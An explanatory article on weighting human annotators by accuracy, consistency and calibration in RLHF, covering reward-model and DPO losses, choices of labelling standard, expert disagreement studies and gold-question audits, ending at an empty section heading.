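# Weighting annotators by quality in reinforcement learning from human feedback

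## Why the busiest annotators shape the model by default

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer hires annotators, shows them two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. Each judgement is called a preference label. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer the annotators picked.

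Ordinary training gives every preference label the same influence. Someone who labels ten times as much as a colleague therefore has ten times the influence on the model, even if the colleague is right far more often. Quality-weighted training is a general term for methods that give more influence to annotators who are accurate, consistent and well calibrated. These methods come from the statistics of crowdsourcing, research on expert judgement and recent work on learning from preferences.

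### From a preference label to a trained model

A developer starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on good answers that people wrote. The developer then collects preference labels and uses them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for the answer. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting far from its starting point, because the scores are reliable only for answers similar to those the annotators saw.

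Developers collect the labels in different ways. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so a single ranking contained 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn to continue the conversation, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the team used this only to discard the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary and "of equal weight".

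To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

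Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, express this as an average over $n$ labels. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, the average is the loss:

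$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The label adds a penalty of 0.13 to the sum if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the best possible outcome of the reinforcement learning stage and solved for the reward that would produce it. That reward turns out to depend on how much more probable the trained model makes an answer than the starting model did, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt and so cancels in any comparison. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives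 a loss that applies to the language model directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, the frozen starting model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the first to the second.

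Labels with equal weight in the loss can still move the model by different amounts at a given moment. Rafailov and colleagues show that each label moves the model in proportion to how badly the model currently misorders the two answers. When the model's scores for the answers differ by 2, a label that contradicts its ordering moves it about seven times as much as one that agrees, and the same arithmetic holds for the reward model's loss. This factor depends on the answers and the current state of the model, not on who gave the label. An awkward consequence is that a mistaken label moves the model more when the model has the order right than when it has the order wrong too.

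### One term per label

Sorting the terms of either loss by annotator makes the hidden weights visible. If annotator $a$ gave $n_a$ of the $n$ labels, and $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the average loss on that person's labels, then

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\,\mathcal{L}_a.$$

The weight on each person is their share of the labels. Accuracy appears nowhere.

In an invented case with two annotators, A gives 10,000 labels and matches the correct answer 62% of the time, while B gives 1,000 labels and matches it 90% of the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the prompts are alike, errors are random, and the reward model learns only the score gap between a better answer and a worse one. The best-fitting gap is then the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong labels.

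| | A | B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Share of the loss | 91% | 9% | 100% |
| Correct labels | 6,200 | 900 | 7,100 |
| Wrong labels | 3,800 | 100 | 3,900 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 90% | 64.5% |
| Fitted score gap | 0.49 | 2.20 | 0.60 |

The reward model would learn a gap of 2.20 from B's labels alone and 0.49 from A's alone. From both together it learns 0.60, close to what it would have learned without B. A's wrong labels alone outnumber all of B's labels by almost four to one. The pooled model still scores the better answer higher, because random errors partly cancel, but only by a small margin. A's share of the loss would still be 91% if A's accuracy fell to 50% or rose to 100%.

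Counting all labels equally would be correct if annotators shared one preference mechanism, because no label would then carry more information about a given pair than any other. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model assumes this, so it uses the same probabilities whoever provides the label. But annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on differences between raters, notes that the pooled objective ignores who gave each label and fits an average rater who corresponds to no actual person. In the invented case, however, the average rater resembles A.

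Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a stronger version of this point. Under their assumptions, a model trained on pooled labels has the same expected effect on people's welfare as a lottery that draws one annotator for each question, with probability equal to that annotator's share of the labels on it, and answers as that annotator would. If A and B label every kind of question in the same ten-to-one ratio, the lottery picks A ten times out of eleven. The proof requires that people's preferences be linear in a fixed set of features and that users ask the same mix of questions as the annotators saw. A large network that changes its own features during training meets the first condition only approximately. Still, the result undercuts the idea that pooling is neutral, because the developer sets the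 weights by deciding who enters the labelling pool.

Two common practices change how annotators' labels are counted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* averages the loss over all the pairs in a ranking, because those pairs are so closely related that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as separate examples. An annotator's influence then depends on the number of rankings they complete, and a ranking of nine answers counts no more than a ranking of four. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that when several people label the same pair, the standard step is to take the majority vote before training. Each pair then contributes one term to the loss, and a busy annotator's advantage is that they vote on more pairs.

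### How lopsided the labelling is

Real projects can be as uneven as the invented one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data when the team first vetted its workforce. The team judged workers on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. It did not filter anyone by label quality, and later found that crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. If the researchers' choices are the standard, A's 62% is ordinary. Volume also depended on the platform. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced data much faster than those on Upwork and supplied about 80% of the datasets, though the team found it easier on Upwork to pay by the hour and reward careful work.

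*WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, employed 56 contractors. The top five provided around half of the data, counting written demonstrations and comparisons together. The contractors were mostly graduates, worked for hourly pay after a paid trial, and agreed with the researchers 74% of the time, so annotators can be good even when a few of them provide much of the data.

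Older evidence comes from *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), which examined three datasets of text written by crowdworkers. The five most productive people had written about 70% of one dataset, and a single person had written 24% of another. A language model could identify that person's examples with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.8. On that same dataset, accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points when the test examples came from people whose work was not in the training data. Writing text reveals more of a person's individual habits than clicking on one of two answers, so the result applies to preference labels only by analogy.

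A few busy annotators do not have to dominate a dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 annotators in five countries gave a median of 67 comparisons each. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, and the most active completed 249, well under 1% of the total.

Whether anyone can correct an imbalance afterwards depends on whether the dataset records who gave each label. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) observes that public datasets for studying diverse preferences leave out annotator identifiers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) gives the example of HelpSteer2, which contains aggregated scores but doesn't identify who gave them. MultiPref is one of the few exceptions. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts separately labelled each of its 10,461 comparisons.

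### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

"Quality" covers several properties, and an annotator can be strong on one and weak on another. Accuracy, written $p$, is the probability that an annotator's label matches the chosen standard, such as the answer a panel of experts agrees on. Many papers call it reliability. Consistency is how often an annotator makes the same choice when shown the same item again, or an equivalent one such as the same two answers in reverse order. Calibration is how closely an annotator's stated confidence matches how often they are right at that confidence.

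Suppose A always picks the longer answer, a habit that *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) lists among the prevalent biases in RLHF. If the longer answer is better on 62% of prompts, A is 62% accurate and perfectly consistent. An annotator who is also right 62% of the time, but whose errors are random and independent on each viewing, gives the same answer twice in only 53% of cases ($0.62^2 + 0.38^2$).

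Random errors shrank the score gap to 0.60 but did not reverse it. The length rule can reverse it on the 38% of prompts where the shorter answer is better. A labels 3,800 of these prompts and gets every one wrong, while B labels 380 with the usual 90% accuracy and gets 342 right. Only 8% of the labels on these prompts therefore favour the better answer. Because A's errors are consistent, they are easy to learn, and a reward model that can detect length will learn the wrong order for the whole group.

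High accuracy guarantees high consistency, but an annotator can be consistent without being accurate. If an annotator gives different answers to the same two-way choice, one of them must be wrong, so B, who errs 10% of the time, can contradict themselves on at most 20% of repeated items.

Suppose B claims to be 99% sure of every label. That implies 10 mistakes in 1,000 labels, but B makes 100, so B is accurate but overconfident. A could say "62% sure" every time and be perfectly calibrated without being any more useful. The difference matters if labels are weighted by stated confidence, because B's 100 mistakes would then count at nearly full weight. Many datasets don't allow anyone to check calibration. The contractors for *WebGPT* could mark an answer as "better" or "much better", and the team merged the two before training. Strength of preference is a poor substitute for confidence anyway,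 since a person can be certain that one answer is slightly better.

### Weighting, removing and correcting

An annotator weight is a single number that scales how much all of one person's labels count. Giving each of B's labels a weight of 10 and each of A's a weight of 1 would split the loss evenly between them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weights of this kind, with a reliability score for each annotator built from several consistency checks. Used alone, this score would be very high for an annotator who always picks the longer answer.

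A label weight applies to a single judgement, so annotator A's labels might count fully on cookery and hardly at all on tax law, which would be impossible with a single weight for all of A's labels.

Removing an annotator means setting their weight to zero. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, do this with ordinary chatbot users who occasionally choose between two replies. They generate the replies with two models of unequal strength, infer how attentive each user is from how often they prefer the stronger model's reply, and keep only the labels of users who score above a threshold. Removal is a blunt method because it discards correct labels too. Dropping A would cut the wrong labels from 3,900 to 100 but also lose 6,200 correct ones.

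Correcting a label changes its content, usually by reversing it. This can recover information that the other methods waste. On a two-way choice, an annotator who is right 20% of the time is as informative as one who is right 80% of the time, provided the developer knows to flip the first annotator's answers. When errors are less predictable, flipping helps only if more than half of the flipped labels were wrong.

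### Where the methods come from

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating clinicians' error rates when the true answers are unknown, by estimating both together. Crowdsourcing later posed the same problem on a much larger scale, with many strangers labelling many items for small payments. *Crowd-PrefRL* applies an aggregation method from that literature to preference learning, on the grounds that a majority vote cannot account for users who consistently give poor feedback. A separate line of work, which Liu and colleagues survey, builds differences between annotators into the Bradley–Terry model by multiplying the score gap by a number for each annotator. The number is near zero for someone who picks at random and large for someone whose choices follow the scores closely. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) returns to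 the older approach and estimates each annotator's reliability jointly with the hidden correct labels. It explicitly assumes that every comparison has a true preference, even where the topic is controversial or subjective.

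## Choosing what counts as a good label

The same annotator can be accurate by one standard and poor by another. The invented example came with the correct answers, but a real developer has to decide where to get them. The options are facts that anyone can check, the developer's own judgement, agreement among the annotators, and expert consensus.

### Four candidate standards

Some answers contain claims that someone can check objectively, such as the dose of a medicine. Under a factual standard, the more correct answer is the better one. This works well where mistakes are serious and there is a source to check, but it gives no basis for choosing between two answers that both give the right dose when one takes six paragraphs to reach it. Knowing the correct answer also doesn't always determine the label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives the example of who won the 2020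 US presidential election. The question has a correct answer, but Coyne thinks the public should have a say in whether a model gives it or declines to take a position.

A developer can instead write an answer key and score annotators against it. This suits matters such as tone, where a company is entitled to a house style, but it assumes that the staff want the same thing, which is only partly true. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* cites an earlier project on summarizing text in which researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If they shared one view and strayed from it at random, each researcher matched that view about 84% of the time ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$). B, who matches it 90% of the time, would then agree with any one researcher's key on only 77% of items, and A on 58%. A key written by one person therefore makes good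 annotators look worse than they are, and any key the staff write leaves out what they don't know.

Agreement among annotators needs no key. Two people who guess will agree half the time on a two-way choice, so researchers usually correct for chance with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each chose at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they agree on every item. If each annotator picks each side half the time, raw agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46.

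Judging annotators by their agreement with others assumes that they have the same target and make different mistakes. If they share a mistake, this standard rewards it. Suppose A and nine others always pick the longer answer. These ten agree with each other every time, while B agrees with them on about 60% of prompts and comes last in the pool.

Agreement also depends on which outputs annotators compare. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had experts compare six AI systems that write long, researched answers, and found that agreement rose substantially when the comparison covered only three systems of clearly different quality. An annotator who happens to receive close pairs will therefore look worse than a colleague with easy ones. Screening annotators does not necessarily raise agreement either. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, screened labelers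 agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had taken no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

Expert consensus seems to avoid these problems, because experts know things that crowdworkers and developers don't. It suits fields where training affects what a person notices in an answer. It is less useful for questions of taste, where a degree gives a person's judgment no extra weight, and it depends on the experts agreeing.

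### What the annotators are there to do

The right standard for a good label depends on why the developer wants other people's judgements. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Under extension, annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases its staff have no time to decide, and the staff can overrule any label they think is wrong. Under evidence, annotators tell the developer something it doesn't know, either a fact or what a community thinks, so the developer has a reason to take their labels seriously even when it disagrees. Under authority, annotators are a representative group that decides how the model should behave. Their labels count because of who they are, and there is no independent correct answer to check them against.

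| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check labels | Example from Coyne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Developer's answer key, or agreement among annotators | Whether the model should sound excited or neutral |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among annotators | Whether a medication dose is correct |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither a key nor agreement | Whether repeating offensive words from song lyrics is offensive |
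| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither a key nor agreement | Whether to take a position on a political controversy |

Weighting annotators by accuracy makes sense in the top two rows. In the bottom two, an annotator who disagrees with the majority may be doing what the developer recruited them to do, and giving them a lower weight would distort the result. Checks for random clicking are reasonable in every row, because random clicks don't reflect anyone's judgement.

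A developer that claims to let the public decide, then removes annotators who disagree with its staff, destroys the independence it was relying on. Using annotators to extend the developer's own judgement is harmless when the goal is factual accuracy, because it then means finding people who know the facts.

A single preference label often mixes several of these questions. Coyne notes that even "helpfulness" includes correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and recommends collecting a separate label for each quality, with its own standard. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne replies that a single overall label already involves that trade-off, without anyone stating it.

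### Two choices from 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT project mostly followed the extension model. Coyne quotes the team as saying it was aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. The cutoff for rankings was demanding, slightly higher than the rate at which researchers in the summarization project agreed with each other. B, with an expected score of 77%, would barely have passed.

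Candidates also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Coyne points out that asking this makes more sense if they will supply evidence than if they will imitate the researchers.

The team then tested whether its reward models had merely learned the habits of particular labelers. It split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the excluded group's choices, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose work was in the training data. The screened labelers evidently had similar preferences, as expected, since they were selected for agreement with the same researchers. The unscreened group is a better test of whether outsiders share those preferences. Its members also preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3, at about the same rate.

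By contrast, Anthropic's team did not screen for agreement, although it banned a small number of crowdworkers who produced very poor data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that crowdworkers could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". The team hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give as good a return as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Coyne classifies this as evidence, but the team more modestly explained that it wanted to evaluate training techniques, not define the two words. The crowdworkers' 63% agreement with Anthropic's researchers does not measure their accuracy, because nobody had asked them to judge as the researchers would.

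Anthropic separated helpfulness from harmlessness and found that reward models trained mainly on one performed much worse than chance on the other. An annotator who judged helpfulness perfectly could therefore score below chance against an answer key for harmlessness.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

Two crowdworkers and two experts labeled each pair in MultiPref, so it can be used to test directly whether experts agree. *ResponseRank* (2025) defines the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and reports 227 annotators in total, while *Diverging Preferences* reports 189. Annotators could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or clear.

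*Whose Gold?* reports that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items. On 27.6%, the experts agreed with each other and the pair of crowdworkers did too. So when the experts agreed, the crowdworkers also agreed with each other about 55% of the time. The crowdworkers' agreement rate across the whole dataset is probably lower, since items that experts agree on are likely to be easier for everyone. The experts may well therefore agree with each other more often than the crowdworkers do, even though they disagreed on half the items.

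Some of this disagreement is minor. *Diverging Preferences* examined all four labels per pair, set aside pairs where everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference, and found disagreement about the better answer on 39%. On 11% of pairs, annotators clearly preferred opposite answers. Overall agreement was 0.268 on a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more heavily. HelpSteer2, which used crowdworkers without an expert group, reached 0.389, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because its annotators scored each answer separately.

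Overall results can hide all this. *Whose Gold?* found that expert and crowdworker labels gave the same ranking of the six models in MultiPref on the items where each group was unanimous. A developer who compared only the rankings would conclude that the choice of annotators hardly mattered.

### Why annotators disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into three groups: the data (such as an ambiguous prompt), the task (such as unclear instructions or a poor interface), and the annotators (who differ in background and preferences and also make errors). Only the errors are a good reason to give an annotator a lower weight.

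*Diverging Preferences* estimates how common each cause is. The researchers read samples of contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and recorded the likely reasons for disagreement, often more than one per pair. Length and level of detail were a factor in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Prompts open to more than one reading were a factor in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may miss or judge less harshly, in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error.

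That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the method supports. The researchers inferred the reasons from the answers, so a careless click on a pair of unequal length would look like a dispute about length. They also agreed only moderately on the reasons, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) suggests that the format of the task affects which pairs annotators disagree on. In the experiment, 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, both by rating each answer from 1 to 5 and by choosing between the two. Two students judged each pair, and the same students worked in both formats. Agreement on the better answer was almost identical in the two formats (kappa was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for choices). But students mostly disagreed on different pairs in each format (the correlation was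 0.2), and they expressed the same preference in both only 60% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that very few pairs are ambiguous in themselves. However, with only two students per pair, which pairs show disagreement depends heavily on chance, and that alone would weaken the correlation.

Format made more difference in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality. Individual experts' rankings had correlations with the group's ranking of 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items in pairs, and 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated items one at a time. One reason may be that people use rating scales differently. The share of scores at the extreme ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Experts can evidently agree fairly well on an overall ranking, though this is easier than agreeing on individual items.

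### Three psychiatrists and no consensus

Experts ought to be likely to agree about mental health, because the stakes are high and their training is long. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to judge 360 answers from four language models to invented mental health prompts. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences, then independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

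The main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}.$$

The rater term grows when one person scores everything higher than another. The residual covers random error and disagreements about particular answers. An ICC of 1 means the raters always give an answer the same score, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.087, for whether the model was clear about its own limits, to 0.295, for active listening. With all factors pooled, the ICC was 0.269, so roughly 73% of the variation came from the raters or error.

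Interviews showed that the three psychiatrists judged answers differently. The first began by asking whether an answer could hurt someone, and scored it generously if it couldn't. The second worried that a safe but cold answer would drive a person away from help. The third emphasized the user's culture and circumstances, which a model has no access to, and gave high boundary scores only to answers that included a statement that they came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so the third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. The first was satisfied if an answer wasn't presented as therapy and included a suggestion to seek professional help. Of the 170 answers that the first psychiatrist scored 4 on boundaries, the third scored 163 as 2.

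More training might not close such a gap. Jafari and colleagues argue that one of the two would have to abandon a defensible clinical position, and that long discussion might produce conformity instead of better judgement. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average score more stable. By the usual formula for averages, 16 raters with this level of agreement would bring the ICC for boundaries up to 0.60, which counts as good. But the average could still be a score that neither side would give.

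The low coefficients may exaggerate the disagreement, because the ICC falls when the answers are similar in quality, even if the raters are fairly close. The average deviation between the psychiatrists was only about half a point. This deviation was highest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), and lowest for those about ADHD (0.461). A preference label would also remove some of the disagreement, though not all of it, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still choose the same answer from a pair. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.90), while another's were almost unrelated (0.05), so the two would probably weigh a warm answer against a cautious one differently. Since nobody scored the same answer twice, the study can't separate differences between the psychiatrists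 from inconsistency within each of them.

The study shows that qualifications, shared instructions and a practice session don't guarantee that annotators will agree, though its three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't represent their profession. Developers therefore need to check how well their annotators agree, and Jafari and colleagues note that major papers on RLHF rarely report this.

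### Measuring the panel first

A developer who plans to use experts as the standard should first have several of them label the same items independently. The sample needs the same mix of easy and close pairs as the real work, or the measured agreement will be misleading. The developer should then calculate agreement separately for each type of task, because experts might agree about drug doses but disagree about how to talk to someone in distress.

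When experts mostly agree, their consensus can serve as an answer key for scoring other annotators. When they don't, the developer should look for an ambiguous prompt or a vague instruction, fix it and measure agreement again. If the experts still disagree, the developer can adopt a rule of its own, such as requiring the model to state that it is an AI, and score annotators on whether they apply it. Such a rule goes beyond what the experts agreed on, so the developer should present it as its own policy, not as expert opinion. Jafari and colleagues suggest another option, having experts declare their approach in advance and keeping the labels from each approach separate. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers.

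Scoring annotators on items where experts disagree hides real differences in quality. When two experts split on a two-way choice, any annotator agrees with exactly one of them, so if the key for each item comes from one expert chosen at random, every annotator scores 50% on average. Suppose the experts split on half the items, as they did in MultiPref, and that A and B have their usual accuracy of 62% and 90% on the other half. A then scores 56% overall and B scores 70%, so the gap between them shrinks from 28 points to 14. Using only the items on which the experts agree restores the full gap, but it gives the developer no reason to trust B over A on the rest.

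## Measuring each annotator's accuracy, consistency and calibration

After choosing a standard, a developer can measure each annotator against it. Expert review and gold questions (items with an answer fixed in advance) measure accuracy, repeated pairs measure consistency, and scores for stated confidence help measure calibration. Every estimate comes from a sample, and a small one can easily make a good annotator look bad.

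### Checking labels against an expert

The most direct check is to have an expert label a random sample of the pairs an annotator has already judged, and count the matches. If the annotator's true accuracy is 90%, an estimate from 50 labels will usually fall between 82% and 98%, and halving that range takes four times as many labels. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) note that teams mostly choose the sample size without justifying it, and that the samples are often small. They suggest acceptance sampling, in which the inspector decides in advance how many labels to check and how many mistakes to tolerate, then accepts or rejects the whole batch. This can cut the sample size by up to half. It works for deciding whether to keep an annotator, but weighting requires an estimate of the annotator's accuracy, which a pass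 or fail doesn't provide.

Preference labels are harder to audit than labels on photographs, because careful people often disagree about which answer is better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how much difference this disagreement makes. In their model, an annotator with effort rate $\eta$ judges that share of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The effort rate differs from accuracy because a careful annotator can still prefer the answer that an expert rejects.

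For a given pair, let $q$ be the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first answer, and $q_e$ the probability that the expert does. Averaged over all pairs, the annotator's label matches the expert's with probability

$$P(\text{match with expert}) = \frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \bar c = \text{average of } 4\left(q-\tfrac12\right)\left(q_e-\tfrac12\right).$$

The number $\bar c$ measures how clear the pairs are and how closely the expert's preferences resemble the annotator's. It is 1 if careful annotators and the expert always choose the same answer, and 0 if every pair is a toss-up. If careful annotators and the expert each choose the more popular answer 77% of the time on every pair, $\bar c$ is about 0.3.

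Suppose a developer wants to tell an annotator who is always careful ($\eta = 1$) from one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs ($\eta = 0.8$), with a 5% chance of error in each direction. If $\bar c = 0.3$, the careful annotator matches the expert on 65% of pairs and the careless one on 62%. By the usual normal approximation, where $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the two match rates, the number of items needed is

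$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left[\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)}+\sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)}\right]}{a_1-a_0}\right)^2,$$

which comes to about 2,800. B gave only 1,000 labels in total. Even if the expert and a careful annotator agreed 73% of the time, like the researchers in the summarization project, the test would take about 1,060.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that for any test, not only counting matches, the two error probabilities add up to at least $\tfrac12 e^{-nD}$, where $n$ is the number of items and $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the label distributions for the two effort rates differ on a single item. The bound is very optimistic because it allows a test that uses the true value of $q$ for every pair, which no real expert knows.

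Even so, on three of the four datasets tested (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), reducing the combined error to a reasonable level took about 100 to 500 items per annotator. The fourth, a Skywork dataset, needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. The values of $q$ are estimated from reward models, attribute ratings or GPT-4's scores because the datasets have too few human labels per pair to measure them directly.

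If every pair splits 77 to 23, so that $\bar c = 0.3$, the bound is about 200 items, while counting matches takes 2,800. Real audits will probably need a number much closer to 2,800. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that even a few hundred expert checks a week would be impractical for someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week. A company that could afford those checks could pay the experts to do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts' labels.

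### Gold questions

A gold question is cheaper because the developer settles the answer once and can then put the question to every annotator. It is also more informative if the answer is clear. Suppose careful annotators get 98% of the gold questions right. Someone who guesses on a fifth of them will then get about 88% right. If the developer passes anyone who makes no more than three mistakes, 65 questions are enough to tell the two apart with the same 5% error rates.

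Developers can ask gold questions before the work starts, as a qualification test, or mix them into the work itself. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) recommends that a qualification test cover the different kinds of question in the task. For mixed-in questions, *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from earlier research: set the number of gold questions to the square root of the number of labels the person gives. A would answer 100 gold questions and B about 32. Each accuracy estimate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, which is enough to tell A from B but not 90% accuracy from 85%.

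Gold questions stop working when annotators recognize them. If the pool is small, the same questions recur, and workers can tell each other which ones they are and answer only those carefully. One remedy is to generate a large pool automatically. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011) asked Mechanical Turk workers to make similarity comparisons in batches of 50, and 20% of each batch were comparisons on which earlier workers had overwhelmingly agreed. The team had already noticed that most of the seemingly random answers came from a few people, and reports that the gold items, along with a daily limit and a minimum approval rating, greatly reduced cheating.

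Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, adapt the idea to preference labels. They argue that a gold question needs a clear answer, because when two answers are equally good, a thoughtful annotator's labels look the same as guesses. It also needs the same format as the ordinary questions, so that annotators can't spot it. In their method, an existing reward model estimates the probability $\hat q$ that the first answer is better for every unlabelled pair. The certainty of a pair is $2\,|\hat q - \tfrac12|$, which ranges from 0 when $\hat q$ is one half to 1 when $\hat q$ is 0 or 1. The developer takes the most certain pairs, between a few tens and a hundred, as gold questions and can ask experts to remove any bad ones. In most of the six preference datasets on which the team tested a reward model, its choices matched the existing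 labels for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs.

The team also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and participants earned a bonus for getting both right. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like the others. For the rest, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

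| Type of gold question | Accuracy on ordinary pairs: both gold questions right | Accuracy on ordinary pairs: at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both types of question identified less accurate annotators. The ordinary-looking questions produced the larger gap, 11 points compared with 7, but with seven ordinary pairs per person and 45 people in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. The ordinary pairs were also easy, because the team chose only those for which a reward model gave the accepted answer a probability above 90%. The experiment therefore shows that gold questions can detect inattention, but not whether they predict how well someone judges close pairs.

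Using a reward model to choose the questions adds another risk. If the model has learned to favour long answers, it will be most certain about pairs where the longer answer also looks better in other ways. If A always picks the longer answer, A could answer nearly every gold question correctly and still be wrong on 38% of the real work. Experts who filter the list should therefore make sure it includes pairs where the shorter answer is clearly better.

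### Showing the same pair twice

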